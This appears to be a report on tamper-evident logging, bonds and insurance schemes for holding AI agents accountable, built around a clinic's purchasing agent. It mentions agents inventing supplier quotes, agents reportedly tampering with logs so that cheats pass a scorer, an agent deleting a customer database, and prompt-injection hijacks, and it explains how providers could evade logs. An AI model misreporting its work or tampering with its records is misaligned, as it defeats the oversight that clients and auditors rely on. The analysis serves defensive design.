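An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log as of one checkpoint. The auditor also needs to know that today's log extends yesterday's, since a dishonest provider might have replaced the end of the log overnight. She can check this with a consistency proof. Suppose the log had three entries yesterday and has seven today. The provider sends five hashes, one each for entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor can recompute yesterday's root from the first two hashes and today's root from all five. If both roots match the checkpoints she holds, the first three entries are the same in both versions.

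A consistency proof covers only the checkpoints that someone chooses to compare. If the manager and the auditor follow different versions of the log, each will still receive valid proofs. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each checkpoint to auditors as soon as they receive it, and auditors to compare checkpoints from different sources. Clients must act promptly because one who withheld a checkpoint could later help the provider roll back the log.

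### What witnesses can guarantee

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) shows how much such checking can achieve in the best case. It describes a system for networks whose computers belong to different owners. Every computer, or node, keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Other nodes, acting as its witnesses, fetch the log, run the node's official software on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

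*PeerReview* guarantees that if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, directly or through a series of messages, the correct nodes will eventually hold proof against it or an accomplice that passed on the effects, or will suspect one of them indefinitely. It also guarantees that a correct node can always defend itself, because no correct node will ever hold valid proof against it. In the notation used for bonds, e is zero for the offences *PeerReview* can prove, which is attractive in a system that might one day decide who loses money.

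The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- each node has a cryptographic key tied to a lasting identity, and signs its messages
- a correct node's software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs
- messages between correct nodes eventually arrive
- for every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct, and that witness checks it periodically

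Language models often violate the second assumption, which makes it harder to check an agent by rerunning its work. The last assumption is the least likely to hold for a commercial provider. The guarantee fails if the provider appoints all the witnesses, or if the witnesses are honest but never check the logs.

Even when every assumption holds, tamper-evident logs miss some misconduct. Two dishonest nodes can deal with each other undetected as long as nothing they do affects an honest node. A node that ignores a message can only be suspected of misconduct, because the network may have lost or delayed the message. A node can also misreport the outside world, as when a weather station records a light breeze as a gale or an agent invents a supplier's quote.

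An example in *PeerReview* shows why witnesses need to share evidence. A node with 10 units of storage to lend grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each grant looks proper to the client who receives it. The node has promised 13 units, but no one can detect this without combining the two clients' evidence. A provider that promised the same $2,000 of credit to two clinics could escape notice in the same way.

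Guaranteeing that all misconduct is eventually detected also makes the number of messages grow with the square of the number of nodes. Haeberlen and colleagues found that this limits the system to some hundreds of nodes. If a high probability of detection is enough, the traffic grows far more slowly.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest practical test of public tamper-evident logs has been with website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement by a company called a certificate authority that a certain key belongs to the bank's address. Any authority can generally issue a certificate for any address, so one careless or hacked authority endangers every site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar obtained a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

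Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, whose design they published in 2013. Authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued public certificates without such promises. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents, Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

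The logs let anyone find a bad certificate, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it during internal testing. Symantec reported 23 such test certificates, but Google said its staff found several more after a few minutes with the logs. Symantec looked again and counted another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. More findings followed in 2017, and by late 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system. Symantec had no bond at stake, but browser makers could punish it simply by excluding its certificates, which destroyed their value, and the logs supplied evidence that Symantec couldn't dispute.

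In that case, one of the world's richest technology companies was looking for certificates issued for its own name. Facebook also built a monitor, which in 2016 found certificates for some of the company's addresses that its security team had not expected. A contractor had requested them for legitimate reasons. Smaller sites can use free search tools or alert services, but someone has to sign up and read the alerts.

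Even expert watchers can miss evidence in a public, tamper-evident log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the network company that uses that internet address for a popular public service. The evidence was public for up to a year and a half before anyone acted on it, and the matter came to wide attention only in September 2025. Cloudflare sells certificate monitoring itself, but it admitted that its system had not raised alerts for certificates of this type and that it had left some monitoring switched off because the alerts were noisy.

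Certificate Transparency has reduced the problem of split views, in which a dishonest log shows a browser a tree that contains a false certificate and shows monitors a tree that doesn't, without fully solving it. *Right to History* states that consistency proofs guarantee that a log has not forked, but this holds only among checkpoints that someone has compared. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force drafted a "gossip" protocol for exchanging checkpoints, but it never became a standard. Chrome instead requires promises from logs run by at least two different operators, so that hiding a certificate would normally take collusion. It also checks a small sample of promises against the logs it knows about, but a split view aimed at a few people could still go undetected.

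Certificate Transparency had two advantages that a log of a purchasing agent's orders would lack. Certificates are public by nature, whereas a clinic's orders reveal its suppliers and prices. Browsers also refuse unlogged certificates, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log everything, but suppliers accept unlogged orders. If suppliers or payment companies demanded an inclusion proof before accepting an agent's order, the agent would find it much harder to make unlogged purchases.

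### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these techniques in a prototype for agents and measure each layer separately. Their recorder intercepts every tool call and writes an event with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the automatic rules that evaluated it, and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the approver's identity
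- the command that actually ran
- its result
- the documents and earlier outputs the agent had used
- the versions of the software involved
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

For the clinic, recording the first and fourth fields separately would show whether the model requested $1,840 and the harness sent something else. The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning traces vary between models, may reveal trade secrets and may be subject to contracts that forbid logging them. Under the Singapore guidance described earlier, however, developers should record reasoning. Without the reasoning, an adjudicator would know what the agent did but might struggle to tell whether it misread a page or invented a price.

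The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into Merkle trees of about a hundred events each. It combines each tree's root with the previous one, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap, and sends only the resulting 32-byte hash to a public blockchain.

To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two entries. They tried four attacks with each version of the system.

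| Attack | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a forked history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain caught nine of the ten edits (90%) and missed the one to the final entry, as expected from the three-line example. There were no false alarms. These percentages confirm that the software matches the mathematics, but they don't estimate how often the system would catch a real cheat. The Merkle trees caught the last edit because the verifier still had the hashes from when the recorder sealed the batch. An attacker who controlled the machine could rebuild those hashes too, unless a copy had been stored elsewhere.

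Tamper-evident logging adds little time or storage. Recording an event takes a median of about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes. An ordinary log in the same test took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system adds about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. The abstract mistakenly presents the totals as the added amounts. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder seals a batch and signs a transaction, but that delay would hardly matter to an agent waiting for a web page. In a replay of five real sessions by a coding agent, 38 events in all, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

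Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but about $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices, so the dollar figures are illustrative. Smaller batches cost more but shorten the time in which an intruder could rewrite recent events unnoticed. At one event per second, using batches of 10 instead of 100 would cut that time from 100 seconds to 10 and raise the layer-2 cost to about $23.

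The clinic's agent writes three entries per order, so a batch of 100 would take more than 30 orders to fill. The provider could freely alter the entries for the glove order until then, perhaps for weeks. Sealing a batch after every order would solve this, and at the assumed prices each anchor costs about a quarter of a cent.

The clinic's need for a blockchain is less clear. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare theirs with signed summaries, public logs and time-stamping authorities, and conclude that only the blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. They concede that the alternatives, none of which they tested, may be cheaper and simpler for two parties with an agreed auditor. A manager who receives a signed checkpoint by email after each order already has most of what she needs. The blockchain is more useful when one company's agent delegates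 work to another's and the two companies share no auditor.

Even then, the parties have to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. If the provider ran two accounts and told the clinic about one and the auditor about the other, each would find a perfect series of anchors. So the provider has to publish its account where everyone can see it. The provider can also anchor late, which leaves recent events open to change, and only someone watching the schedule would notice.

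The recorder protects privacy through selective disclosure. It encrypts the contents of each event under a separate key derived from a key for the whole batch. In a dispute over the gloves, the provider can hand over the keys for three events. The adjudicator can then decrypt those events and check their hashes against the anchored root, but cannot read anything about other clinics' orders. However, a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch. The scheme also relies on the provider to cooperate and to keep the encrypted files. If the files are lost, the anchor still proves that a record existed, but nobody can recover its contents.

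A structured log may also be easier to check. In one artificial scenario, a text search for the relevant rule check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. But Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures, wrote the queries themselves, and used a bare text log for comparison, so an investigator with good commercial tools would probably gain less.

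### Formats, products and law

A log is more useful if an outsider can read it without the provider's help, which requires a common format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one to the IETF. Each record includes the agent, the time, the type of action, its outcome, how well the agent's identity had been verified, and the SHA-256 hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. The document is an individual's draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The March 2026 version was due to expire on September 29.

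The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and uses hashes instead, but hashing doesn't always keep them secret. A price up to $2,000 has only 200,000 possible values in cents, so somebody who knew the rest of an order could hash it with each possible price and find the one that matched.

Hash chains can also conflict with European privacy law, which can require a company to erase personal data, because erasing an entry breaks the chain. Sharif proposes that the company replace the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the old hash, and that checkers accept the broken link. A dishonest provider could cite privacy to replace an awkward entry with a tombstone, which would leave a visible gap but destroy the evidence. *aiAuthZ* instead chains the decision on each request together with hashes of the contents, so the company can erase the contents without breaking the chain or making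 the decisions unreadable.

Working software exists too. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a free package by Brian Kuan that adds a hash-chained log to an agent with one line of code. Kuan's design calls for an outside witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash, and he plans to fund the project by selling that service. He says vendors adopt such logs because "it closes deals" with customers who would otherwise have to take the vendor's word. But he says his users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He also says that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved after the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved roughly 17,600 actions; only a copy kept elsewhere could have filled the gaps.

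Legal requirements are weaker than some of this work implies. The Singapore guidance says regulators are converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act does require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it does not prescribe a blockchain or any cryptographic protection. A provider could comply with an ordinary text file that it can edit. Sharif's draft says Article 12 also requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the adopted text has no such clause. It instead lists the purposes the records must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release.

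Sharif gives August 2026 as the start of the duty, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the high-risk requirements, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys gloves would probably fall into neither group, so the clinic would have to ask for a tamper-evident log in its contract.

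## The case for bonds settled by logged evidence

If the clinic's contract does require a tamper-evident log, and the log shows the $90 payment to the discount club, the manager can prove what happened, but she still has to get her money back. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Hua and colleagues describe the usual ways of claiming as slow and subjective. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025, the company's chief executive promised a refund, but only out of goodwill.

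A bond would make the money available to collect, but not if the provider could keep it by rewriting the log unnoticed. An agent may also try to rewrite the log. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs so that a scoring program would accept their cheats.

The argument for combining bonds with tamper-evident logs is that the log gives the adjudicator evidence that the accused can't secretly change, and the bond gives the client a reason to read the log, because the client is paid if a breach is proven. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) defend the need for the log in *Auditable Agents*, where they argue that nobody can decide whether an agent complied, or who was responsible, without trustworthy evidence of what it did.

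### How verifiable agent insurance works

Hua and colleagues call their system verifiable agent insurance, although it has no insurer and no premium, only the provider's own money.

The provider first writes a promise as a short program that reads a session's log and returns either "satisfied" or "violated". Five templates cover destructive actions without permission, actions outside an agreed scope, payments to unapproved merchants or above a cap, data sent to unapproved recipients, and actions repeated too often. For the clinic, the provider would fill in the payment template with the three glove suppliers and the $2,000 limit.

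The provider then registers the promise with a smart contract on Base, a layer-2 network of Ethereum, and deposits a reserve. The contract stores hashes of the program and its settings. To add the discount club to the approved merchants later, the provider has to register a new promise.

During the session, the harness passes every tool call and approval to recording software, which stores them on the provider's machines and sends the clinic a signed checkpoint after each record. When a promise requires the user's permission for an action, an approval counts only if it came before the action and names the same session, tool and inputs, so permission to pay $1,840 for gloves would not cover a payment of $1,900.

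If the software sent checkpoints only after each action, the provider could let the agent join the club and never sign the record. So the software also signs an announcement of each call and waits for the clinic's own program to store it before running the call. If the purchase later disappears from the log, the clinic still has a signed statement that it was about to happen. For users who keep no checkpoints, the software also writes a hash of the log to the blockchain, by default after every ten records or 30 seconds, and again when the session closes.

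A manager who finds a breach files a claim, attaches her newest checkpoint and posts her own bond, which is meant to discourage unfounded claims. She normally has 30 days from the end of the session, which should be long enough for the gloves and the bank statement to arrive. The provider then has three days to send the log to the verifier. The verifier compares the log with every checkpoint, runs the promise's program on it and reports the verdict to the smart contract, which moves the money.

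### A claim for 0.1 ether

Hua and colleagues give the example of a promise with a payout of 0.1 ether, Ethereum's currency, and a reserve of 1 ether. If an ether is worth $3,000, the payout is $300 and the reserve is $3,000. Hua and colleagues don't specify the size of the user's bond, so suppose it is 0.01 ether, or $30.

When the manager files her claim about the discount club, the contract takes her 0.01 and sets aside 0.1 from the reserve, leaving 0.9. The claim can then end in four ways.

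| What happens | Manager receives | Reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The log matches the checkpoints and shows the payment | 0.11 ether | 0.9 ether |
| The log matches and shows no breach | Nothing, and the provider gets her 0.01 | 1 ether |
| The provider sends no log in three days, or one that does not match | 0.11 ether | 0.9 ether |
| The verifier gives no verdict, and she withdraws after ten days | 0.01 ether | 1 ether |

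The manager gains 0.1 ether if the claim succeeds and loses 0.01 if it fails, so filing is worthwhile if she thinks it has more than a one-in-eleven chance of success. If her bond were as large as the payout, she would need better than even odds. A small bond encourages clients to look for breaches, but lets through many weak claims that the provider has to answer.

The reserve covers ten payouts across all the provider's customers, so an eleventh successful claimant would have to wait for a new deposit. Each session can also produce only one payout per promise. Once the agent has paid one unapproved merchant, paying nine more in the same session does not increase the provider's possible loss under that promise.

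The payout is fixed in advance and may not match the damage. Here the clinic would receive $300 for a $90 loss. Hua and colleagues also discuss the agent Lobstar Wilde, which sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A promise to cap payments could have caught the transfer, but a $300 payout would hardly have helped the owner. They object that compensation under current business terms may bear no relation to the loss, but their own system can have the same fault. They have not modelled how a provider should choose the payout or the reserve.

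### When the log is missing

A provider that can't produce a matching log loses the claim, even if nobody has shown that its agent did anything wrong. This rule keeps a provider from escaping a valid claim by destroying the log, since it would have to pay as much as if it had handed the log over.

Hua and colleagues tested the rule by filing 16 claims against their own sessions on Base's main network. The provider won all six claims about actions the user had approved, and the user won all eight about real breaches or doctored logs. In the last two, the provider had deleted the record of a forbidden file change before any hash of it reached the blockchain. The provider won when the user filed without a signed checkpoint, because the shortened log matched everything on the blockchain, but lost when the user attached the checkpoint. A client whose software doesn't keep the checkpoints therefore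 remains exposed to such early deletions.

The rule will sometimes punish honest providers. If the provider's database is briefly unavailable, the recording software holds new records in memory, and a crash at that moment destroys them. If the client already has a checkpoint that covers those records, the provider can no longer produce a matching log. The provider also loses if the promise's program fails to run. Hua and colleagues therefore warn that a payout does not prove a violation by the agent. A clinic that chose its provider by counting past payouts could mistake poor record-keeping for dishonesty.

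In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen and colleagues treat silence more leniently, as grounds for suspicion but not as proof. A silent node can clear itself by answering later, and until then other nodes can refuse to deal with it. The harsher rule is easier to justify for a company with three days to send one file, since a network delay would rarely last that long.

Courts in Europe will soon apply a milder version. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers defective products, including software, that reach the market after December 8, 2026. If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. However, the claimant first has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible and must still prove the damage, and the defendant may rebut the presumption. Under verifiable agent insurance, the manager only has to post her bond,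 and the provider has no chance to explain why the log is gone. (The clinic could not use the directive for its glove order anyway. It compensates individuals for injury, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data.)

*TessIndex* (2026) proposes an identity system for agents that holds the client's payment in escrow until a group of verifiers agrees that signed receipts show the task was executed properly. A provider without receipts is not paid, but it does not forfeit a bond under this rule. The drawback is that verifiers have to examine every task, whereas the verifier in Hua and colleagues' system works only when somebody files a claim.

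### How many violations the system caught

Hua and colleagues checked their promises against logs from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to hidden instructions in the data that are meant to hijack it, for example to make it send money to an attacker. Each successful attack counts as a violation. In τ³-bench, a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop has to follow a written policy while dealing with simulated customers. In ClawsBench, an agent does tasks in simulated workplace services, and here it ran on the open-source harness OpenClaw.

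The existing labels for τ³-bench and ClawsBench don't identify every policy breach, so three language models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) labelled each run, and their majority verdict became the label. Two people then labelled a random 30 runs from each benchmark and resolved their disagreements. Their verdicts matched the models' on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. The ClawsBench labels are less reliable than this agreement suggests, because the models flagged only one of the five violations that the people found in that sample.

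| Benchmark and model | Runs with violations | Caught, original harness | Caught, updated harness | False alarms, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | not tested | 7 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | not tested | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 |
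| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 20 of 298 (6.7%) |

The pooled rate of 63.6% is not typical of any of the benchmarks. AgentDojo supplies 427 of the 709 violating runs, and without it the system would have caught 18% of the rest. AgentDojo also suits the method because its attackers pursue specific goals, such as a transfer to a particular account. For one attack, the researchers wrote a promise forbidding the exact phishing link the attacker wanted to send, but a provider would not know that link in advance.

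The 79.8% comes from changing what the harness records. In the original τ³-bench, customers consent to changes during conversation, and a simple program can't reliably recognise that consent. Hua and colleagues added a tool that the agent uses to ask the customer to approve an exact change, and the tool logs the answer. Checking promises against these approvals caught 136 of the violating runs. With the updated harness, the rate outside AgentDojo rises from 18% to 59%. The pooled 79.8% reuses AgentDojo's original results. They conclude that providers should design an agent and its rules together, so that the log contains the evidence needed to check the rules.

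Many of the violations that the system still missed involve false statements. To catch those in 81 of the τ³-bench runs, it would have had to determine whether something the agent told the customer came from the customer or from a tool. The clinic's two invented quotes are a similar case. A program can count the one price request in the log, but it has to interpret the agent's report to detect that the agent claimed three quotes. If the provider made the agent enter each quote in a fixed field with a link to the supplier's logged reply, a program could check that every quote had a source.

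With the updated harness, false alarms rose slightly, to 22 of 298 runs, or 7.4%. In 15 of these, the user had given permission in ordinary language, but the promise did not take that permission into account. For example, one user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address, which was missing from the structured list of permitted recipients. The other seven depended on how to read an ambiguous policy. One rule told the agent to read files before sharing them outside the company, and the agent shared an unread file that the user had named.

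These rates are only rough guides to p and e, the chances that a dishonest and an honest provider lose their bond. Hua and colleagues ran the check on every log, but in practice it would run only after a user noticed a problem and filed a claim. A detected run can also contain a different violation from the one the promise identified. On τ³-bench with the original harness, 44 of the 49 catches were for a policy that the labelling models had also marked.

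### Running costs and assumptions

The system adds little delay to each tool call. Recording and committing add less than 20 milliseconds, or less than 80 with signed checkpoints. With OpenClaw, the checkpoints account for 49 milliseconds, about 1.3% of the 3.8 seconds the agent takes per call. Nian and colleagues measured a smaller median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in their system, which screens each action before it runs and keeps a tamper-evident record.

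Blockchain fees for a session of 20 file writes were about half a cent or less on Base, not counting the cost of opening the session and registering the promise. Filing a claim cost another half cent, and the verdict cost about 0.2 cents. For a log of 10,000 records, the provider took 0.4 seconds to sign and send the evidence, and the verifier took 0.3 seconds to reach a verdict. The idle reserve will probably be the larger expense for most providers, and Hua and colleagues have not evaluated its cost.

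The guarantees hold only if the provider has connected the unmodified recording software at every point where the agent can act, and the agent can't alter the harness or forge an approval. They cover only actions that reach the software. If the provider leaves the payment tool unconnected, the clinic will receive a perfect series of checkpoints with no purchases in them. Relying on the provider to connect every tool is a lot of trust to place in the company that has to pay when a breach appears. The design also doesn't cover work that the agent delegates to another agent without the recording software.

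Even an intact harness records only what a tool call reveals. One user reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the contents of his home directory with a single shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes. A promise could require approval for that exact command, but the log would not show which files the command would delete.

The verifier also has to be honest. In the working version, a single trusted service decides every claim, and the smart contract pays according to its decisions. A slow verifier only delays the manager, who can withdraw her claim after ten days and file again if the deadline has not passed. A corrupt verifier could award the whole reserve to false claimants or reject every valid claim. Hua and colleagues suggest replacing the verifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the provider prove that it ran the check correctly without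 revealing the log. They have not built this, and it would not help if the log were already incomplete.

### Paying for repairs

A fixed payout for a broken promise is of limited use to a client whose data the agent has destroyed. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a protocol, Recourse, that first tries to repair the harm and then pays for any damage that remains.

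Suppose the clinic's agent also maintains its stock database. Before the agent may delete anything, the provider registers a contract that names the database, the backup to restore from, the evidence required and a formula for the payout, say $5 for each lost entry and $2 for each minute of downtime, up to $1,000. The agent then wrongly deletes 500 entries. The backup restores 440 of them, and the database is down for half an hour. The clinic receives $300 for the 60 lost entries and $60 for the downtime. (The $1,000 cap and the two-part formula follow the main example in Bindschaedler and colleagues, where the bond is $10,000, but the rates are invented.)

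Repair comes first so that damages can be counted. If the contract took the bond immediately, someone would have to estimate the harm, and the estimate could be disputed. The protocol excludes harm that nobody can repair or measure in advance, such as leaked data, lost reputation and irreversible payments.

That excludes much of what a purchasing agent might do wrong. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard for agents that handle a client's money. The agent's fee sits in escrow, and an underwriter assesses the risk and arranges collateral before the agent receives the funds. The client can go ahead without the underwriter. The only test so far is a simplified simulation. In it, underwriting could substantially reduce users' losses, with trade-offs for the underwriter's solvency and for merchants.

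Recourse requires stronger evidence than verifiable agent insurance does. Two signed receipts record what the agent did and how the repair went. A claim can settle without an arbitrator only if the company that hosts the database has signed the evidence or anyone can reproduce it from public data. If a receipt is signed only with a key that the agent's provider controls, the claim goes to arbitration. If the repair receipt never arrives, the bond is frozen, and the case goes to an arbitrator or to a default set in the contract. The provider can't withdraw the money, but it doesn't lose automatically, as it would under Hua and colleagues' rule.

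A claim with sufficient evidence succeeds unless someone disputes it in time. The claimant posts a bond, and so must any challenger. If both bonds are $100 and inspecting the claim costs $20, a challenger wins $100 when the claim is false and loses $100 when it is true, so a dispute pays only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be false. If inspection costs $100, a dispute never pays. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that low-value claims may go unwatched for this reason. In their simulation, uncompensated loss rose from 3,782 units to 18,853 when claims were inflated and nobody challenged them. When colluding challengers could sway half of the disputes, the system rejected 58% of valid claims.

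Recourse is also a weak deterrent against deliberate cheating because it ties the payout to the loss. A provider caught cheating pays only enough to cover the client's remaining loss, and a cap may reduce that amount, so a provider that sometimes escapes detection can still profit.

In the main test, Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a database and injected faults. Uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units with permission checks and local repair alone to 2,470 with Recourse. Payouts account for 1,198 units of the difference. The other 1,332 come from actions that Recourse did not allow, so the admission rules reduced uncompensated harm by more than the bond did. Across ten versions of the simulation, the average reduction was 49.8%, plus or minus 12.6 percentage points.

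A bond larger than the cap on a single claim didn't reduce the loss from isolated failures, because no payout could exceed the cap. It helped when many failures came at once. A bond of ten times the cap covered bursts of eight failures but ran short at sixteen.

The protocol has had little testing on real systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues also ran 60 trials of it on a local database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service. In 19 of them, the protocol blocked the action because it went beyond the agreed scope. The researchers' own software signed all the receipts, so under the protocol's rules every resulting claim would have needed an arbitrator.

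Their estimated fee for an undisputed claim on Base is $278, more than a quarter of the $1,000 cap, which would make small claims pointless. But they assume a transaction price thousands of times higher than what Hua and colleagues paid on the same network. At those lower fees, the same claim would cost about three cents, before any bonds or arbitration fees.

An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule left exactly as much harm uncompensated as the blockchain version did. Bindschaedler and colleagues justify the blockchain on other grounds: neither side controls the money, outsiders can dispute a claim, the provider can't block a payout, and the record outlives the provider. A clinic and a provider that trust the same outside company hardly need the blockchain, just as they hardly need to anchor a log.

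## The case for relying on other safeguards

A clinic that wins a claim gets money, usually after the harm is done. Some researchers would therefore put other protections first: limits on what the agent can do, proof of which program ran, or ordinary liability and insurance. They can still consider bonds and logs useful.

### Restricting what the agent can do

Suppose the clinic's agent has a login for the whole office system and emails the patient files to a stranger. Forfeiting a bond can't undo the leak. Recourse, the protocol that repairs damage before paying for it, excludes leaked data for this reason. The agent doesn't need patient files to buy gloves, so the clinic loses almost nothing by removing its access to them. Removing access protects the files equally well whether the agent is dishonest, confused or hijacked.

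In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison of ways agents can establish that they are trustworthy, Hu and Rong (2025) describe bonds as "largely ex post" because a bond can't prevent a single catastrophic act that is detected only later. Bonds also work badly against an attacker who is willing to lose the bond to do damage, or who stands to gain more than it is worth. Hu and Rong treat hard limits on language-model agents as non-negotiable, including narrow, short-lived permissions, caps on how often an agent can act, and a separation between the model that plans and the software that acts. Even *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchains for agents, accepts that a ledger can't determine whether a tool call is safe, and calls strict limits on authority an indispensable baseline.

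Limits also make bonds cheaper. In the earlier example, deterring a theft of $50,000 took a bond of about $86,000, at an expected cost of nearly $2,600 per task. If the clinic gives the agent a payment card with a $2,000 limit, the bond needed under the same formula falls to about $3,450, and its expected cost to $103. If the card also works only at the three approved suppliers, the agent can't send money to an accomplice elsewhere, so it has even less to gain from stealing.

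A spending limit is more reliable if the bank enforces it, because a limit in the agent's harness works only if the provider has switched it on. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025, moves some of this control outside the agent. Hu and Rong write that each purchase comes with a signed "mandate" recording what the user authorised, such as a spending cap, and that the agent never handles the sensitive card details.

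Other restrictions control how outside text can influence the agent. Hua and colleagues discuss CaMeL, a defence that keeps an agent's sequence of steps separate from the data it reads. If a supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to join a discount club, the page can't add a purchase to the agent's plan, though it can still supply a false price.

Hua and colleagues regard such safeguards as important but doubt that they can prevent every failure, because there are so many ways to attack an agent. One of their examples is the July attack on Hugging Face. (It is doubtful that a bond would have stopped OpenAI's agents either, although it could have paid for some of the damage.)

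Much dishonesty is also possible within sensible limits. An agent with a $2,000 card and three approved suppliers can still invent two quotes and pay $1,840 for gloves that another supplier sells for $1,640. The manager could prevent this by collecting the quotes herself, but then she would have little need for the agent. Hu and Rong acknowledge that overly constrained agents perform poorly and that the right balance is hard to find.

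### Proving what ran

A provider could advertise one model and run a cheaper one, or edit the model's answers before anyone sees them. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. A tamper-evident log would preserve the forged answers without showing that they were forged. The paper's framework, VET, instead attaches to each output evidence that it came from the agent the provider declared.

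The evidence that requires the least trust is a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that a particular program produced a particular result from some data, without revealing the data. For example, the provider could prove that no payment in its log exceeded $2,000 while keeping every price secret. The provider rewrites the check as a set of equations that all hold only if the program ran correctly on a log with the published hash. It then uses a solution to those equations to compute a short proof that anyone can test quickly. Without a valid solution, the provider has practically no chance of passing the test. The clinic has to trust the mathematics, the software and, for some types of proof, a one-time setup.

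The drawback of zero-knowledge proofs is the computation they require. Grigor and colleagues estimate that producing one takes 100 to 10,000 times as long as running the program itself. They put the time at about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits. LeNet-5 has 61,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small today, has about 130,000 times as many. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore practical for checking a spending limit, but not for proving that a large model wrote a given sentence.

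Trusted hardware is much faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In remote attestation, the clinic checks this signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected. Grigor and colleagues estimate that the program takes at most about 30% longer to run. But the clinic has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the chip, and an attacker who extracts a signing key could forge an attestation for any program.

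Most agents call a model through an API, a connection to the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A sealed processor at the provider can show that the harness ran as stated, but it cannot show the same for the model, which runs elsewhere. To cover the model, the model company would have to rebuild its service around such processors, which Grigor and colleagues consider typically infeasible for a large service. Having several computers rerun the model is expensive, and their answers may differ. Grigor and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is sufficient for agents that call a model this way.

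For such agents, they favour a notarised connection. The provider already has a transcript of its encrypted session with the model company, but an outsider can't rely on it because the provider holds the same session keys as the server and could have written both sides of the exchange. With a notarised connection, an outside notary takes part in the encryption without seeing the text, so the provider can't complete the session alone. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript. The provider can later reveal selected parts and keep its password and private instructions hidden.

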